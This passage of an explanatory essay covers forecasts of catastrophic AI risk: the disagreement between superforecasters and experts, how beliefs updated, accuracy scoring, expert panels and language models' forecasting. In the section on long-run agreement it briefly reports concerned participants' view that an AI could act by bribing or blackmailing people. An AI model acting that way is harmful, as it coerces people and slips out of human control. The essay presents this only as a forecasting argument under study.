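Among the crux questions that resolve by 2030, each side would learn most from seeing people it trusts change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simply deference, since a trusted person's change of mind suggests that convincing new evidence has appeared. Neither side gave as much weight to the other side's authorities, and learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would, in expectation, push the two sides further apart.

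Either answer to the mathematics question would hardly affect the dispute. The question was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. It had no informational value for the median sceptic. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% if AI solved one of them and about 24% if it did not.

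Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would respond to several cruxes at once. If testers found that AI could sustain itself, AI would probably be closer to writing and releasing better AI on its own, so adding the separate effects would not give a reliable total. The one-point figure applies to a single question, and everything people learn by 2030 could move their forecasts much further.

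The conditional forecasts are also shaky. One crux was a scenario in which AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median risk in that case was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour, which was lower than where they had started. Concerned participants often said that particular new policies would change their forecasts little, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of how policymakers and the public were reacting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong also questioned the criteria for the METR crux, arguing that meeting one of them would take a team of human engineers if the model needed specialised hardware. If the criteria are that hard to meet, a "no" in 2030 would be weak reassurance.

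### Agreement about the long run

The two sides agreed about much of the technology but differed over what would follow. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would build such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

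The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays from cost and regulation. Concerned participants replied that an AI could act through computer systems or through people it had bribed or blackmailed, and that human-level AI would speed up research on AI itself.

The forecasts came closest over the next thousand years. Participants considered a group of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being caused by AI. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of them and the sceptics 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with this result, and Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing. The concerned group put 35% on the period before 2100, 3% on the next century and 1% on the rest. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12%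 and 20%. (The sceptics' three medians add up to nearly 40%, another case of medians that do not sum.)

Timing is only part of the explanation, because the question about the longer period also covered a wider group of outcomes, including disasters that humanity would survive. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider group of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, so most of the fall in the ratio comes from including those disasters. The longer period matters more when the gap is measured in percentage points. For the wider group of outcomes, the gap is 27 points by 2100 and 10 points over a thousand years. The two sides may still disagree widely about extinction over the longer period.

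Karger considers economic growth key to the tournament's disagreement, but participants were split on what fast growth would imply for the risk of catastrophe. The concerned group's median chance of world growth above 15% in some year by 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one and four no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had kept powerful AI under control.

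Karger also finds support for a general difference in worldview. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to do so for other risks too. In the collaboration, the two sides disagreed about which outcome to treat as the default. Many sceptics saw extinction as the end of a long chain of events that must all happen. Five steps with a 25% chance each would give about a 0.1% chance of extinction. Many concerned participants thought survival required everything to go right, and if there are four requirements, each with a 93% chance of being met, the chance of catastrophe is 25%. Both calculations are valid, and they happen to reproduce the two groups' opening medians.

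Rosenberg and colleagues add that the concerned group relied more on theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the group reasons that way about other subjects too. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, however they usually reason. The project had no comparable debate on another subject, so the evidence for a difference in worldview is suggestive at best.

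### Confirmation-seeking or different priors

In the 2025 journal version of the tournament study, Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were ideal Bayesians, who revise their probabilities exactly as the evidence requires. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when no outcome will come soon enough to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the most worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts and made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

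Different priors, the probabilities people hold before seeing a particular piece of evidence, could also explain the deadlock. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that rational people must agree if they have identical priors and their current beliefs are common knowledge between them. The paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and without it rational people can go on disagreeing.

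Rosenberg and colleagues note that the two sides started with different priors and got little new evidence from reading each other's comments. People with different priors can interpret evidence identically and still move further apart. Suppose one person starts at 25% and another at 0.1%, and both see evidence that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Bayes' rule doubles the odds for each of them, so the first moves to 40% and the second to 0.2%, and the gap grows from about 25 percentage points to about 40. To reach 25%, the sceptic would need evidence 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and eight weeks of discussion are unlikely to provide that.

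The forecasting pattern reported by Karger and colleagues also fits this explanation. Current data limit what anyone can sensibly predict for next year, but they leave prior beliefs much more influence over forecasts for 2100. The overestimates of how much other people worry are better evidence of bias, though they may only reflect the common habit of judging others by oneself. Without feedback, a complacent sceptic is also as unlikely to be corrected as an alarmed expert. One reader of the institute's summary did see an imbalance, because people who work on AI safety would be among the most important in history if they were right, while superforecasters would lose little by moving to 2% or 3%. That is a reason to check the experts' arguments carefully, but it cannot show that the arguments are wrong.

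Different priors are the simpler explanation for why so little changed, but they leave open where the priors came from. A habit of seeking confirmation may have helped form them. Small changes of mind are also common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of surveyed scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas the 2023 participants had only each other's arguments and the news. The project's peer-reviewed version is Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

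The cruxes can be used to test the two explanations against each other, because participants stated in advance how much each answer should change their views. If their views change by roughly that much as the answers come in, different priors may be enough to explain the gap. If they find reasons not to change their views, confirmation-seeking becomes more plausible.

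## Scoring the forecasts and putting them to use

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in September 2024, Karger predicted that the tournament's short-run questions would give "muddled" results. He thought superforecasters would be more accurate on some questions and experts on others, perhaps including those about AI, where events were moving fastest. For example, both groups seemed to have underestimated the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024. The superforecasters had forecast $35 million and the experts $65 million, so he expected the experts to be closer.

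Karger doubted that scoring the short-run forecasts would show who was right about long-run risk. He and his colleagues had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and the two groups made much the same short-run forecasts. When both groups predict the same thing for 2024, the outcome can't favour either.

### The questions that resolved by mid-2025

The Forecasting Research Institute published its accuracy report in September 2025, after 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. (Each date or part of a question apparently counts separately toward the 172.) Karger's prediction held up well. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to each of four results in AI.

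| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Their score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
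| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Progress surprised both groups, and it surprised the superforecasters more. Language models have since solved important open problems in mathematics, as de Neufville noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting too much progress, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

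Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. But the experts' advantage on AI and their disadvantage on climate technology partly cancel out in these overall scores, so the scores are a poor guide for someone who wants a forecast about AI alone.

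In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, in which case the AI specialists did better partly because AI happened to advance quickly.

The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are far from independent. Better language models raise scores on all such tests at once. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three are about 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. If a single development explains all four, the evidence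 favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

Neither group did well against simple rules. Individual participants failed to beat either a rule that always predicted no change or one that continued the current trend, though they easily beat educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The no-change rule must have missed the jump in AI scores, so its success depended on how many questions were about quantities that hardly changed.

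Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its top sixth. The median showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but not the trend rule. A median can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, such as the participants' underestimate of AI.

To test whether short-run accuracy was related to views of long-run risk, the institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, as Karger had expected. Worried and unworried participants had made similar short-run forecasts, so the test was unlikely to show that either group was more accurate.

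More questions resolve in 2030, including several on hydrogen, carbon capture, labour force participation and the use of nuclear weapons. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area, exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought "no" very likely.

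### Making a decision with two numbers

Someone who needs a risk estimate now cannot wait until 2030. Karger would run the whole calculation with each group's number and see whether the conclusion changes, rather than pick one group or average the two. If the conclusion stays the same, the dispute between the groups doesn't matter for that decision. If it changes, the decision-maker should be much less confident in it.

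Karger thinks the most exciting use of the forecasts is to show readers how a study's results depend on whose forecasts it uses. His example is Clancy's study of the returns to science, which weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the danger that it makes new catastrophes possible. Rodriguez, who had also interviewed Clancy, said that the choice between the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts made a very large difference to the results.

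To illustrate the method, suppose a research programme would save 2 million lives but raise the risk of extinction from AI by a fiftieth of its present level. With eight billion lives at stake, the added risk would cause 4.8 million expected deaths under the experts' 3% forecast and about 600,000 under the superforecasters' 0.38%. The programme would therefore do more harm than good by the experts' forecast, but not by the superforecasters'. If it would save 10 million lives instead, the benefit would outweigh the harm under both forecasts, and it could be approved without settling which is right.

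Averaging the two forecasts would hide this, and the decision would depend on a choice of formula that few readers would notice. The ordinary average is 1.69%, which puts the loss at 2.7 million lives and rules out the smaller programme. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for numbers that differ by a large ratio, is about 1.07%, which puts the loss at 1.7 million lives and allows the programme.

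Karger's advice doesn't cover what to do when the two forecasts disagree, and someone still has to approve or reject the programme. The decision-maker could work out how much weight on the experts' forecast would change the decision. With a weighted average of the two forecasts, the smaller programme is worth approving only if the experts get less than about a third of the weight. A committee can then debate whether the experts deserve more than that. Even reporting both forecasts could mislead, because both groups answered in the same format, and a different format might have changed both forecasts.

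### Why governments made little use of crowd forecasts

Rodriguez suggested to Karger that forecasting had turned out to be a fun game with little practical use. Karger partly agreed. Weather forecasts have clearly saved lives, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago uses an index of retail sales that he helps produce. Its economists trust the index because they can see how a model calculates it from data they understand. He sees less evidence so far that probabilities collected from the public, or even from experts, are useful in the same way.

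After the Good Judgment Project showed that ordinary people could match or beat experts in some areas, US intelligence agencies tried to use such forecasts. Karger cites a study by Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz, who found that the agencies did not build the forecasts into their internal reporting, even though they were accurate. Bureaucracy was part of the reason. Analysts also had little to gain from taking part, since people might soon forget a good forecast and a bad one could make them look bad. Decision-makers wanted to examine the explanations behind the forecasts and were not ready to act on a number alone.

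Karger thinks those officials may have had a point. A policymaker can more easily defend a decision based on an analyst's account of how events might unfold than one based on a "black box number" from people recruited online. The early tournaments scored accuracy but not the quality of explanations. This is partly why the 2022 organisers paid for good rationales and published an 800-page report, though Karger recommends that very few people read it in full.

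Explanations can reassure people who use a forecast, and can also help them see when it no longer applies. An official who knows that a forecast assumes slow regulation can discard it when a strict law passes. But a fluent explanation can also make a poor forecast persuasive, so forecasts still need to be scored for accuracy even when forecasters give their reasons.

Karger also wonders whether asking people about policies could be more useful than trying again to bring their risk estimates together. People whose estimates differ by a factor of ten might still agree that companies should be liable for harm their AI systems cause.

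### From one tournament to repeated panels

In its later panel on nuclear risk, the institute asked participants how particular policies would change the risk. It used surveys instead of a four-month online platform. Surveys take far less of a busy specialist's time, which should make it easier to recruit people who would never join a tournament, but they give participants no chance to argue with each other.

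The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began its surveys in the summer of 2025 and had 339 experts when its first report came out that November. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public every month. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can tell a real change of mind from a change in who replied, which dropout made difficult in the tournament.

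The panel's first repeated question asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025 with those they gave in April and May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them.

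On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, is 2047, against the experts' 2050. They expect AI to be 80% reliable by 2028 at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts expect this by 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', but the comparison is loose because the definitions and the experts have both changed since then.

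Even these forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. The panel's experts expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

In May and June 2026, the panel made forecasts about catastrophe, using much the same definition as the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The middle row of the table comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

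| Panel experts' forecast of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The tournament's experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, more than twice the panel's 5%. For a catastrophe from any cause, the panel's experts gave 10%, half the tournament experts' figure and close to the tournament superforecasters' 9%. AI became far more capable between the two studies, so it is unlikely that the panel's forecasts were lower because experts in general had become less worried. The panel draws on AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, and probably has a smaller share of people who study extinction professionally.

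The panel thinks smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%.

In June and July the panel forecast benefits under the same two scenarios, which allows a rough version of Clancy's comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the experts expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. But they also put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 eight percentage points higher if progress is rapid. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the added risk means at least 64 million expected deaths. At 1.15 million lives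 saved a year, offsetting those deaths would take more than fifty years.

But those three diseases are only part of the benefit. The experts also expect US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress, and similar gains elsewhere could outweigh the added risk. The forecasts also don't show how much of either difference AI itself would cause, because a world with rapid AI progress might differ in other ways, such as fiercer competition between states.

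The panel has had trouble with question wording too. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description when the time came. The institute at first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. The forum writer titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A panellist might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a quarter of the others to call it rapid. That person would answer 25% for rapid progress while giving it a probability of zero. The institute had chosen the wording so that it could score the answers later. It corrected the report's text and maintained that the main findings stood.

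Another question was when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had already released the models, so the suspension did not count, and a forecaster who had predicted it almost exactly would get no credit.

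### Forecasts by language models

When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, he thought language models still forecast worse than people, although he had co-written a paper reporting that they could make human forecasters more accurate by assisting them. That year's results on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark, supported his view. Superforecasters ranked first and the median forecast from the public ranked second, ahead of every model. The benchmark's questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the models can't have seen the answers in training.

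A year later the public had fallen to 22nd place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. It projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events and depend less on looking up data.

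Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the latest models had not answered any of the same questions, which weakens the comparison. The institute therefore adjusts scores for question difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, complained in *Not So Fast* that the models were being compared with a human baseline that had not been updated. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

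Another objection applies to the market questions, where forecasters can see the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than they would have by copying that price. After a correction for the number of forecasters tested, none reliably beat it. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between them on these questions may therefore mean only that both stay close to the market price.

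The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by running live contests between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots lost by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 they lost by 0.26 points, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. These contests provide better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench does, and Karger's 2024 view no longer holds for ordinary short-run questions.

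Questions about policy are harder to test. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander says AI has not yet shown it can make conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Only one of the two conditions occurs, so nobody sees what would have happened under the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute has nonetheless begun to publish language models' forecasts of catastrophe. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The panel's experts had said 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The models' individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

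Good scores on short-run questions are a weak reason to prefer the models' figures on long-run risk, since the institute could learn almost nothing from people's short-run accuracy about whom to trust on those risks. The models were probably also trained on many of the published human estimates, so their forecasts are not fully independent. But researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, which would tire a person. They could use that to check cheaply how far its forecast of extinction moves when they ask for odds instead of a percentage.
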